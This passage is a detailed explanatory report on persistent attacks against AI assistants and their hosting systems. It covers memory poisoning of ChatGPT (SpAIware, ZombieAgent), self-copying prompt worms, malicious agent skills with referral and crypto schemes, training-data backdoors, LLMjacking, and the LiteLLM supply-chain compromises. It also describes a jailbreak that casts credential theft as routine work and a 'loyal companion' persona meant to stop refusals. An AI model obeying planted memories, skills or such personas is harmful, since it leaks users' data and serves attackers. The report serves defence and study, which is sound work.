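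| Settings or instruction file | Survives | Usually survives | Survives | Survives only if the installer keeps the old files |
| Model weights | Survives | May not survive | Survives | Survives if the new copy has the same weights |

Updating the model or changing a password does not remove malicious text already stored in the system. A new model version may be less likely to follow that text, but it still reads the same notes and documents. A new password only keeps out an intruder who was logging in with the old one. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026), a software vendor's summary of OWASP's category for these attacks, notes that poisoned memory can persist even after the whole agent is redeployed.

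### Old techniques, stored text and remote control

People use "persistent" for three different things, one of which is a technique that keeps working because nobody has blocked it. For example, the public jailbreak of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already worked on an earlier model. That attack is not persistent by the definition used here, because it left nothing behind and the attacker had to paste it into every new chat.

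Stored text can outlast the conversation and affect later ones in which the attacker takes no part. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT firm Conscia, who says that memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards". The attacker plants a false fact or an instruction once, and the assistant may act on it weeks later.

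Stored text usually gives an attacker influence, but continuing control requires a way to send new commands. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the attack must already be persistent, and the application must fetch text from the internet that the attacker can change. For example, a planted note that tells the model to check a certain web page before every answer lets the attacker give different orders each day, whereas a note praising a brand of wheel will keep promoting the same brand.

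Brodt and colleagues also divide persistence by how the attacker's text gets back into the context window. Retrieval-dependent persistence works only when a search finds the poisoned document. With retrieval-independent persistence, the application adds the text to every conversation, as ChatGPT does with saved memories. They write that the second kind guarantees reactivation. The text is certain to reach the model, but the model may still ignore it.

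They examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 involved persistence, but five of the twelve from 2024 did, as did twelve of the 21 since then, by the count in their table. In one of the cases since 2024, the persistence lasts only for a session. The sample consists of prominent cases, most of them researchers' demonstrations, so it shows what researchers have learned to do but is weak evidence of how often criminals do it.

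### A false note in the example assistant's memory

Suppose a customer tells the example assistant, falsely, that a manager has promised him free express delivery on every order. The model cannot confirm this and declines, but the note it saves at the end of the chat says that a manager approved free express delivery. A week later the customer opens a new chat and asks for it again. The model finds the approval in its notes, which don't mention that the only evidence was the customer's word.

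The claim can also gain authority. It began as a user message, which OpenAI's hierarchy ranks below the deploying company's instructions. If the company's code puts the notes into the same developer message as the system prompt, the claim then has the same authority as those instructions.

In this case a customer attacks the company, and only his own chats change. An outsider could use the same weakness against customers. Hidden text in a product review might lead the model to save a note that the customer asking about wheels prefers a particular brand. If the company also kept shared notes, such as a list of common faults in each wheel, one false entry could reach every customer.

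An employee who reads the second chat will probably notice nothing wrong, since the assistant is following its notes. To find the attack, the employee needs the log of the first chat and a record of which chat produced the note. Deleting the note may not be enough, because the model writes new notes after every chat and may have copied the claim into them. A poisoned review could also lead it to write the same note again. The company has to remove the source, the note and anything the model derived from the note.

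Storing the origin of each note would make this much easier. The company could also stop the model from writing notes in any chat where it has read outsiders' text, though much useful information would go unsaved. A refund limit in the payment software would still apply, so a false note about a larger refund would change only what the model promises.

### Demonstrations on ChatGPT, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI added long-term memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and within three months the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found that outsiders could write to it. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* excerpts an Ars Technica report that describes how he got ChatGPT to record that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat. ChatGPT then used these false details in later conversations. Rehberger reported the problem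 to OpenAI in May 2024, and OpenAI closed his report as a matter of model safety rather than security.

In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a more serious version. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains that the attack only required a user to have ChatGPT read a malicious web page or document. This planted a memory telling ChatGPT to send everything the user typed, and every reply, to the attacker's server, in that chat and all later ones. ChatGPT sent the data through requests for invisible images. OpenAI had partly blocked this route on its website in December 2023, but not in its apps, and Rehberger's demonstration used the macOS app.

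OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the macOS app stopped data from leaving through images, but web pages could still write memories. If a user's memory already contained the instruction, it would have stayed there until somebody deleted it.

Another demonstration that October used a planted memory to control ChatGPT remotely. According to Brodt and colleagues, the memory contained an instruction to keep fetching new commands from a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They call this the first remote control of its kind.

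Later attacks had to get past more safeguards. By 2025, ChatGPT could connect to users' email and files, and OpenAI had separated these connections from memory. A chat that had used a connection could not then use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes how Radware got around these restrictions. ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open the user's email. It could also follow instructions in a file the user had shared to change its memories.

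Radware's file planted two rules for ChatGPT to follow. Whenever the user wrote something, ChatGPT was to look for an email from the attacker with a certain subject and follow the instructions in it. It was also to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The user had to share the file only once, and the attacker could then change ChatGPT's instructions by sending another email. This seems to meet both of Brodt and colleagues' conditions for control, although they do not credit ZombieAgent with it in their table. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which made ChatGPT give harmful advice without any data leaving the account.

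Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. *HackedGPT*, from the security company Tenable, describes seven ChatGPT flaws and attack techniques, some of them persistent, that still worked when GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest model. Neither Rehberger nor Radware reports that criminals used their attacks. Their work shows that attackers could control the model through its memory, and that OpenAI's fixes blocked particular routes but left the model able to store what an outsider told it.

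Researchers have since turned to agents that browse the web on their own. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, reports on a threat model by the security company Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as fact and relies on it weeks later in unrelated work.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory involves marketing. Many websites now have buttons for summarising a page with AI, which can open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these prompts also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, it found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in links sent by email. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold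 security products.

These were real businesses, and they needed little skill. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made code package for adding the buttons. The tools' makers advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

This trick puts the text in the box where the user types, so the model receives it as the user's own request, whereas Rehberger's text comes from a web page the model is reading. Training a model to distrust web pages would therefore not help much. A user who really wants the assistant to remember a favourite source would also write almost the same words.

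Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants changed their advice. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier results. Its examples of serious harm, such as a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract on poisoned advice, are hypothetical. The companies also gained only influence over the assistants, and they could not alter a saved note unless the user clicked another link.

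Even so, the influence could go further than the companies intended. Some of the websites had comment sections, and an assistant that treats a whole site as authoritative may give extra weight to comments that strangers post there.

Users can find and delete a planted note in their saved memories, which most assistants display in their settings. An employer can search its email and web records for links that open an assistant with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" in the prompt. This search identifies people who may have clicked such a link, but the only way to tell whether the link planted a note is to check their saved memories.

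### Shared documents and retrieval stores

A poisoned document can reach many more people than a note in one user's memory. In the example assistant, anyone who can post a review can write to the document store, and the text may reach every customer whose question leads the search to it. It will reach only some of them:

affected chats = chats × *r* × *q*,

where *r* is the share of chats in which the search finds the document and *q* is the chance that the model then obeys it. If *r* is 2% and *q* is 10%, a thousand chats produce about two bad answers. This also makes the attack hard to notice, because an employee who tries to repeat a customer's complaint will usually get a normal reply.

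Mailboxes work as retrieval stores too, so text injected through an email can remain a threat after the session ends, although O'Flaherty writes that prompt injection is a threat only while a session is active. The message behind EchoLeak would have stayed in the victim's mailbox, and Copilot could have retrieved it again in a new conversation. Brodt and colleagues therefore count EchoLeak as persistent. They list similar attacks through a public Slack channel in August 2024 and through documents and calendar invitations in Google's Gemini Enterprise in December 2025.

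To remove the text, someone has to delete the document, its entry in the search index, and any copies. The company could keep customers' reviews in a separate index that the assistant uses only for questions about products. A reviewer could then still mislead a customer about a wheel but could not influence an answer about refunds.

### Prompts that copy themselves

If an assistant reads from its user's store and writes to other people's, a poisoned text can spread. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a prompt could act as a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. In a simulated mailbox, they got an assistant to pass an instruction on to a user's contacts. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a fuller version, Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

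A self-replicating prompt gets the model to include the prompt itself in its output. In the paper's notation,

*G*(*w* ‖ *x* ‖ *y*) → payload ‖ *x*,

where *G* is the model, *x* is the malicious prompt, *w* and *y* are the ordinary text around it, and ‖ joins one text to the next. The payload is whatever else the attacker wants, in this case personal data from the victim's emails.

The test used an email assistant that answers messages automatically and searches old emails for background. The attacker's email, which contains the prompt, first goes into the victim's mail store. When a third person writes to the victim, the search may find the attacker's email and give it to the model. The model's reply then contains private data and the prompt. This reply goes into the third person's mail store, where the process can start again. The attack doesn't require anyone to click on anything, but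 it works only if the assistant stores, searches and answers emails without asking.

The prompt moves on only if the search finds it and the model then copies it:

propagation rate = (chance that the search finds the email) × (chance that the model copies the prompt and leaks data).

These two chances pull against each other, as the results for Google's Gemini Pro show.

| Old emails given to the model | Search finds the malicious one | Model copies it and leaks data | New infections |
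|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | 5–10% | 100% | One per 10 to 20 emails |
| 20 to 30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | One per 2 to 5 emails |
| 35 to 50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About one per 10 emails |

With more old emails in the context window, the search was more likely to include the malicious one, but the model was less likely to copy it exactly. The researchers counted only perfect copies, so the true rates may be a little higher.

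The store held only 50 emails, all from one researcher's account, so the malicious one was easy to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a later version of the study that used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five replies infected a new assistant.

That rate does not say whether a worm would spread. Suppose an infected assistant answers 50 emails before someone cleans its mail store, each from a different person, and a share *s* of these people use an assistant with the same weakness. It then infects

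50 × 0.2 × *s* = 10*s*

others on average. The outbreak grows only if this number is above 1, so more than a tenth of the correspondents would need vulnerable assistants that reply without approval. Having a person approve each reply would probably stop it, because the copied prompt is in plain view.

Cohen and colleagues ran all their experiments on virtual machines on their own laptops, using an application they had written, and reported the findings to OpenAI and Google. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the work shows such a worm is feasible, but that nobody has observed one spreading on public email systems. Morris II also gave its makers no control over the assistants it reached, because the payload was fixed when the attacker wrote the prompt. Radware's ZombieAgent spread less independently because it relied on the attacker's server.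 ChatGPT sent the server the addresses it found in the victim's inbox, and the server emailed the malicious message to each of them, so shutting it down would have stopped the spread.

Two projects moved the idea from emails to agents' own files. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports an attack that infected an agent in a production-scale ecosystem, took lasting control of it, and spread to others over several hops. It worked partly because the agents treated everything in their context windows as equally trustworthy and mistook the attacker's text for routine coordination messages. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that moves between different agent frameworks through files that the agents reload. Both were research demonstrations. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of worm, a program that carries its own language model and uses it to work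 out how to break into each computer.

### Settings, instruction files and skills

Many agents read a file of standing instructions whenever they start. The bicycle company's equivalent is the system prompt, which customers cannot edit. An agent that runs on a user's own computer can often change such files, as can any other program with access to them. A change to the file affects everyone who uses the agent, from the start of every session.

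Criminals have already used this layer, mainly through OpenClaw, an agent that people extend with "skills". A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that anyone can publish on the ClawHub marketplace. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) lists five techniques that the malware-scanning service saw in real skills in February, including some that change what an agent does the next time it starts.

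ClawHub began to scan skills, but Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that it had not blocked between February and May 2026. One posed as an adviser on banks and brokers. It instructed the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always to use the list's referral links, which earned the publisher money. The publisher could replace the list at any time, which would change the recommendations of every agent that had the skill installed.

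This is continuing control over an agent in real use, though only on a narrow matter, since the agent's owner could still get honest answers about anything else. Another of the five went further and had agents pay cryptocurrency into the publisher's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate a token's price.

Reading the skill's instructions would have exposed both schemes, but few users read them, and the automated scanners mostly looked for malicious code. Unit 42 recommends comparing the websites an agent contacts with those named in its skills' documentation. This works best against hidden connections, because a publisher who documents the download would pass the check.

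After Unit 42's report, OpenClaw deleted the five skills and banned the accounts. This prevents new downloads but does not clean computers that already have the skills. Deleting a skill from the computer may not be enough either. Some skills from early 2026 set up a scheduled task outside the agent that kept the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill. Restoring the agent's files would not end this access, because the attacker had a foothold on the computer itself. If the damage is limited to instruction files, comparing them with a known good copy reveals the change, and restoring that copy removes it.

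### Poisoned training data

The deepest place an attacker can store an effect is the model's weights. Most of a model's training text comes from the public web, so an attacker may be able to influence the weights without access to the developer's computers. The usual aim is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a certain phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training text included 250 such documents, but not when it included 100. This contradicts the assumption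 in earlier research that the attacker must supply a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which becomes an enormous amount for a large model.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

The attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length to reach the 0.1% that earlier work assumed. One person could easily post 250 web pages, but the attacker must also get them into the developer's collection and past its filters.

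A model that produces gibberish is mostly a nuisance. If the bicycle company's model had this backdoor, a reviewer who knew the trigger could put it in a review and spoil the answer whenever the search found that review. The researchers chose this effect because it is easy to measure during training. In a separate experiment, closer to a jailbreak, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

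Anyone who knows such a trigger phrase can use it to jailbreak the model in every conversation, and ordinary safety tests will probably miss it because the testers don't know the phrase. But the attacker cannot change the backdoor's behaviour after training, so although the weakness lasts, the attacker can't use it to send new commands.

These experiments leave out much of what a real developer does. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened one kind of backdoor. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the constant number to larger models is an extrapolation. They say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, and they report no case of anyone using the method against a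 commercial model.

### Models with their refusals removed

Removing a model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is much easier with access to its weights. The change persists in every new chat with that copy and gives whoever makes it complete control over the model's behaviour, but only on computers running that copy.

Altering an open-weights model is common practice and hardly an attack in itself. Hobbyists openly publish altered versions and advertise them as uncensored. The altered model may still harm people if someone uses its answers against them. It becomes an attack on a company if an outsider replaces the weights on the company's server, because every customer then talks to the altered model. That requires access to the server, which a chat message alone does not give.

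Customers can sometimes alter closed models too. Souly and colleagues repeated their backdoor experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They never had the weights, and their fine-tuned model was a private version on OpenAI's servers that other customers did not use. The provider can inspect the training examples and delete such a version, but it can do neither when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model.

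A few harmful test questions will reveal missing refusals. A company that downloads an open-weights model can also compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one its developer publishes, and replace an altered copy with the original. But a matching fingerprint only confirms that nobody has changed the file since its release, so this check would not detect that the developer had unknowingly trained the model on 250 poisoned documents.

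## Compromise of the systems that host a model

To replace the weights on a company's server, an attacker must first get into it. Attackers usually do this in ways that have nothing to do with language models, such as using a password that somebody left in published code or exploiting a known software flaw that nobody has fixed.

A model's hosting system consists of the servers, software, accounts and keys that run the model and give people access to it. An attacker compromises the system by gaining control of some of these through an ordinary security failure. The attacker doesn't have to deceive the model, which may still follow every rule its developer trained it to follow while the attacker is using it.

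### What an attacker gains beyond a jailbreak

A jailbreak normally affects only the attacker's own conversation. But an attacker who controls a server that relays requests can read other users' messages and change the replies they get. The attacker can also copy the exact system prompt, whereas one obtained by prompting the model may be partly invented. If the company runs its own classifiers on that server, the attacker can switch them off.

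An attacker with access to the machine that runs the model may also be able to copy the weights. This matters little if the weights are already public, but the provider of a closed model has no more control over a stolen copy than the provider of an open model has over a downloaded one.

OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, which reposts a researcher's diary from August 2026, shows how much data a relay can receive. The researcher had set up a honeypot (a decoy computer that records what attackers do to it) that looked like a model server. Somebody then added it to a service that offered "free" access to models. A stranger's coding agent connected to the honeypot and sent its session history, file contents it had read from the user's system, and a list of the tools it could use. The honeypot only recorded this data, but a criminal running the same server could have sent back tool calls for the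 agent to carry out.

Most published incidents are simpler and involve attackers using computing that someone else pays for. LLMjacking means using another person's paid access to a model, or their model server, without permission.

### A leaked key at the bicycle company

Suppose an engineer at the bicycle company publishes some code, forgetting that it contains the gateway's API key, and a thief copies the key. The table compares this thief with a customer who has jailbroken the example assistant and with an intruder who has taken over the gateway.

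| | Jailbreak in the chat box | Leaked API key | Control of the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price in the system prompt | Yes, if the model reveals it | No | Yes |
| Other customers' chats | Not normally | Not normally | Yes |
| The company's classifier | Has to get past it | Never encounters it | Can send requests around it |
| The provider's safeguards | Has to get past them | Has to get past them | Has to get past them |
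| Computing at the company's expense | Up to the gateway's limit on requests | Up to the spending limit on the account | Up to the spending limit on the account |
| The provider's closed weights | No | No | No |
| What ends the attack | Blocking the customer's account | Replacing the key | Rebuilding the server and replacing every credential it held |

Unlike the jailbreaker, the thief can't learn the company's lowest price, because the system prompt that contains it is on the company's computers and the key only gives access to the company's account with the provider. The thief also can't use the key to send mail from the support address. But the thief can use the model for any task, thousands of times an hour, and the company may not find out until it gets the bill.

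Someone who steals an API key still needs a jailbreak to get help with a nerve agent, because the provider's safety training and classifiers apply to requests made with any key. But the key makes jailbreaking easier, because it gives the thief control over nearly everything in the context window.

A spending limit would reduce the damage. If the assistant normally costs £20 a day, a limit of £60 leaves room for a busy Saturday and stops the thief from spending more than £60 a day. But once the thief reaches the limit, the assistant also stops answering customers.

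### How thieves get the keys

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during the year. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in the Americas and Asia-Pacific. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

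Google places LLMjacking at one end of a range. At the other end are people who persuade a customer support chatbot to do unrelated work, such as writing code. A user who did this with the example assistant would still be subject to the gateway's limits, and would have jailbroken the assistant if the company meant to block such requests. LLMjackers bypass the chatbot and use the account behind it directly.

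The thieves most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud identity tokens, which are credentials that let a person or program act as a particular cloud account. Some were in public code on GitHub. One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, used an account key that the victim had set up badly. The group also ran a web page that claimed to let people join a group of model users, and tricked visitors into pasting in the token that kept them logged in. Stealing this token lets a thief skip passwords and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone), because the user has already passed those checks.

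Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several incidents, the victim had never used the cloud company's language models, and the intruders switched the service on themselves. A company can therefore be LLMjacked without having any AI product. One intruder repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts to avoid the victim's controls, and watched the billing page to track the attack's cost.

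Once inside, the intruders searched code, databases and logs for more credentials. A company that finds unexpected model charges may therefore also have lost source code or customers' data, which could do more harm than the charges.

### Jet Night and the resale of access

Many thieves who steal a valuable key sell the access it gives. Google has observed that some groups break in while others run what it calls LLM Mixers, gateways that pool stolen access and resell it to criminals. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) also reports that Google expects thieves to come to prefer this to cryptojacking, the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

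One such service is Jet Night, named in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a report from the Russian site SecurityLab. It sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250, according to *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026). Google believes the service needs stolen keys to make a profit. It also linked Jet Night to someone who made more than 500,000 calls to a model in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs.

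That is at least

500,000 / (8 × 3,600) ≈ 17 calls per second.

The service would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to pay a $1 million bill honestly, so Google's inference seems reasonable.

It is less clear that the eight hours alone produced the bill. If they had, "exceeding $100,000" would be a surprisingly low figure for Google to give for its victims' worst days. In an earlier case, MSSP Alert reports, the security company Sysdig saw 80,000 calls in three hours, which cost the victim $24,000 to $30,000, or 30 to 38 cents a call. At roughly that price, 500,000 calls would cost between $150,000 and $190,000. The calls to Jet Night's victim may have been far more expensive, since a long document or a top model can multiply the price, or the charges may have built up over more than eight hours.

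Calls can also be cheap. Unit 42 writes that the resale services, which it calls "transfer stations", can generate tens of millions of calls a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, or roughly a cent a call. Because prices vary so much, a limit on the number of calls gives much weaker protection than a limit on spending.

Unit 42 has also handled cases in which a key was added to a transfer station within minutes of thieves finding it, and charges reached nearly a million dollars before the victim stopped them. It is unclear whether this is the incident in Google's report.

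All these figures come from companies that sell security services, and Google also sells cloud computing. These companies have an interest in making the threat look serious, and a business is more likely to call in Mandiant after a $500,000 loss than after a small one. The cases are good evidence of how large a theft can get, but not of how large thefts typically are.

Small thefts may also be much harder to detect. Sysdig points out that cryptocurrency mining sets off alarms by making a processor work unusually hard, whereas a stolen call to a model looks like any other call. A normal user can make 500 to 1,000 calls a day. The thieves in the Google case were noticed because they spent quickly, and a patient thief who took a few hundred calls a day from each of many companies might go unnoticed for months.

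Google advises restricting each key to particular models and uses, capping spending, searching published code for secrets, and treating any unexplained activation of a model service as a critical incident. Restricting a key reduces both the damage and the key's resale value. If the bicycle company's key works only with one small, cheap model, a service that advertises the most advanced models has little use for it.

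### Model servers open to the internet

A company that runs open weights itself may have no provider's key to lose, but it has to protect the server, which many people fail to do. Anyone who can reach an unprotected copy of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, can use it. Sysdig cites independent researchers who counted about 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in more than 130 countries, and says a Cisco survey supports the count.

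The count covers servers that outsiders could reach, whether or not anyone has abused them. Many may be home computers with small models that are hardly worth stealing, and some are probably researchers' honeypots. Anyone who finds such a server can use it without a password. Doing so without the owner's permission is still a compromise, but often a limited one, because the visitor can run the model but not necessarily other programs on the machine.

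Criminals find these servers quickly. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a business in which bots search the internet for open servers, a second system tests what each one can do, and a marketplace sells the access. The tests came an average of two to eight hours after a scan. According to SecurityWeek, the marketplace offered more than 30 models and advertised on Discord and Telegram. Pillar, which sells AI security products, recorded over 35,000 attack sessions at an average of 972 a day, which implies about five weeks of observation. Many of these attacks may have failed.

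Some people who connect to exposed AI services want a free chatbot, while others want a model to run their break-ins. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an example of the second kind, which Symantec, another security vendor, caught in the summer of 2026 with a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. The attackers' program sent the decoy the complete instructions meant for a working model. The instructions were to look for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. The model was given about 74 tools and was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

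In most of the attacks described so far, the attackers' goal was to steal the model. Here, the stolen model "plans and drives the attack", according to Symantec's researchers, and its owner pays for the electricity or the tokens.

The instructions also contained a jailbreak. One part presented the theft of secrets as routine programming work, and another told the model to play a loyal companion for whom refusal would be a betrayal. The attackers needed the jailbreak because some exposed servers are gateways to commercial models, and access to a gateway does not change the model's safety training. Incidents like this one, which combine stolen access with prompts, are the hardest to classify.

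The honeypot ran none of the instructions, so the case shows what the attackers intended, not what their program could achieve. A day later, someone at a different address sent a second request to try to make the honeypot install mining software that seemed to be meant for camera servers. Over the whole period, the honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were only attempts to find model servers, test stolen keys or locate exposed settings files.

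Two other vendors reported similar activity. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* reports that between March and May 2026, three groups used its decoys as the model behind offensive software. The decoys imitated Ollama and LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes requests to many different models. Two of the groups were running automated tools for testing a system's defences, and the third had given OpenAI's Codex agent a persona designed to stop it from refusing. On 12 June, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to run a hacking tool. None of these reports estimates how common the practice is, but several companies observed it independently within a few months.

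### Flaws in the serving software

A password doesn't help if the software behind it has a flaw that lets an outsider in. The programs that run models are new and complicated, and engineers often wrote them for trusted networks.

Ray, which spreads computing work over many machines, is the best-known example. It accepts jobs without checking who sent them, because its maker, Anyscale, expects customers to keep it off the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting this for about seven months on servers exposed to the internet, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency. Anyscale disputed that Ray had a flaw, since it was working as designed. Owners could not fix the problem by installing an update and had to move or shield their servers instead.

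In August 2025 the security company Wiz described three conventional security flaws in Triton, Nvidia's software for running models. Together they let an outsider without a login take control of the server. In one, an error message disclosed too much about the server's memory. An attacker could have copied the models, read users' requests or altered the replies without writing a prompt. Nvidia has since fixed the flaws.

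Gateways have such flaws too. In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed one that allowed command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command. The flaw came from a software kit that LiteLLM had built on. Google expects thieves to target more flaws in this kind of software.

### The LiteLLM compromises

An attacker could also steal the bicycle company's keys through a supply-chain attack, even if the company never published them or left a server open. Most programs include components that other people wrote. In a supply-chain attack, someone slips malicious code into one of these components and waits for others to install it.

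On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install packages. A gateway such as LiteLLM is a good target for a thief because it may hold a company's keys for several model providers at once. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the hidden code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and any secrets in the program's settings. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

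The first malicious version of litellm acted only when a program loaded the affected part. Installing the second version was enough to start the theft, as Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. No model took part in the attack, so even a perfectly jailbreak-proof model would not have prevented it.

LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran on its own code, which attackers had already compromised. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) supports this and attributes the malicious releases to a token that the scanner had exposed. This fits LiteLLM's early suspicion that someone had taken over a maintainer's account, since a stolen token lets its holder publish as the maintainer. Datadog Security Labs, part of a monitoring software company, traces the attack to a campaign called TeamPCP, in which attackers used what they stole from each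 developer tool to compromise the next. They reached telnyx, a package for telephone services, three days after LiteLLM.

The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, and Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, report that PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted them by 16:00 UTC. A mistake in the attackers' code made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the computer it was running on and drew attention. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* concludes that without this mistake, the theft would probably still have been going on unnoticed when the account was published.

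Estimates of the damage differ widely. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version. This is plausible, because LiteLLM normally has about 3 million downloads a day, and

3,000,000 × 40 / 1,440 ≈ 83,000

of them would fall in an average 40 minutes. Some of those would have been requests for older versions. A download isn't a victim, though, since automated systems often install the same package again and again for one company.

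OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test programs. That is about ten times the number of downloads. The figure may include every pipeline that used LiteLLM and could have picked up a bad version, so it is safer to read it as a measure of exposure than of theft.

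Whether a company was affected depended largely on its version settings. Developers can request the newest version of a component or "pin" it to an exact version. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package with everything the gateway needs, had pinned components and was safe. Companies that requested the latest LiteLLM during those minutes got the malicious code, as did some that had never chosen LiteLLM but used an agent framework that depended on it.

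Deleting the package stops the code but doesn't recover the stolen keys. Datadog therefore advises treating every credential on an affected machine as stolen and checking whether the intruders left another way in. Following this advice, the bicycle company would replace the provider's API key, the password to the order database and the login for the email tool, then check each of those systems for signs of unauthorized use. Unit 42 warns that credentials stolen in similar campaigns could supply the resale services for years.

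The March attack bypassed LiteLLM's official release process and did not affect people who used the official container. LiteLLM then built a new release process with isolated environments and more checks, and began signing its container images so that users could verify their origin. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM was compromised again, and its own release pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0, to both PyPI and the container registries, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). A signature shows which pipeline produced a package, so signing alone does not protect users once an attacker controls that pipeline.

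### When the provider doesn't know who is asking

Resold access also weakens the safeguards against jailbreaks. On 24 November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) discusses programs that let a language model carry out a break-in step by step. Developers made most of these programs to test defences. The programs are cheap to run when "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

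A provider has two kinds of safeguard against someone who wants to use its model for a break-in. Safety training and classifiers respond to the request, regardless of who makes it. Other safeguards depend on who the person is. The provider can suspend an abusive customer, connect a series of harmless-looking requests from the same account, or give a less restricted model only to trusted organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

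Resale defeats much of this second group. If a stolen key belongs to a bicycle company, for example, the provider sees the company's account, and suspending it punishes the victim while the attacker moves on to another key. A mixer can also spread one buyer's requests over many victims' accounts and send many buyers' requests through one account, so no single account shows everything a buyer is doing. Symantec's researchers list anonymity and avoiding bans among the reasons attackers use other people's models.

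This matters most for attacks that rely on repetition. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has an independent 1% chance of success, and the provider suspends an account after 20 failures. An attacker with one account succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

With ten stolen keys the attacker gets 200 attempts, and the probability rises to

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Both numbers are too high because real attempts are not independent, but the extra keys still help.

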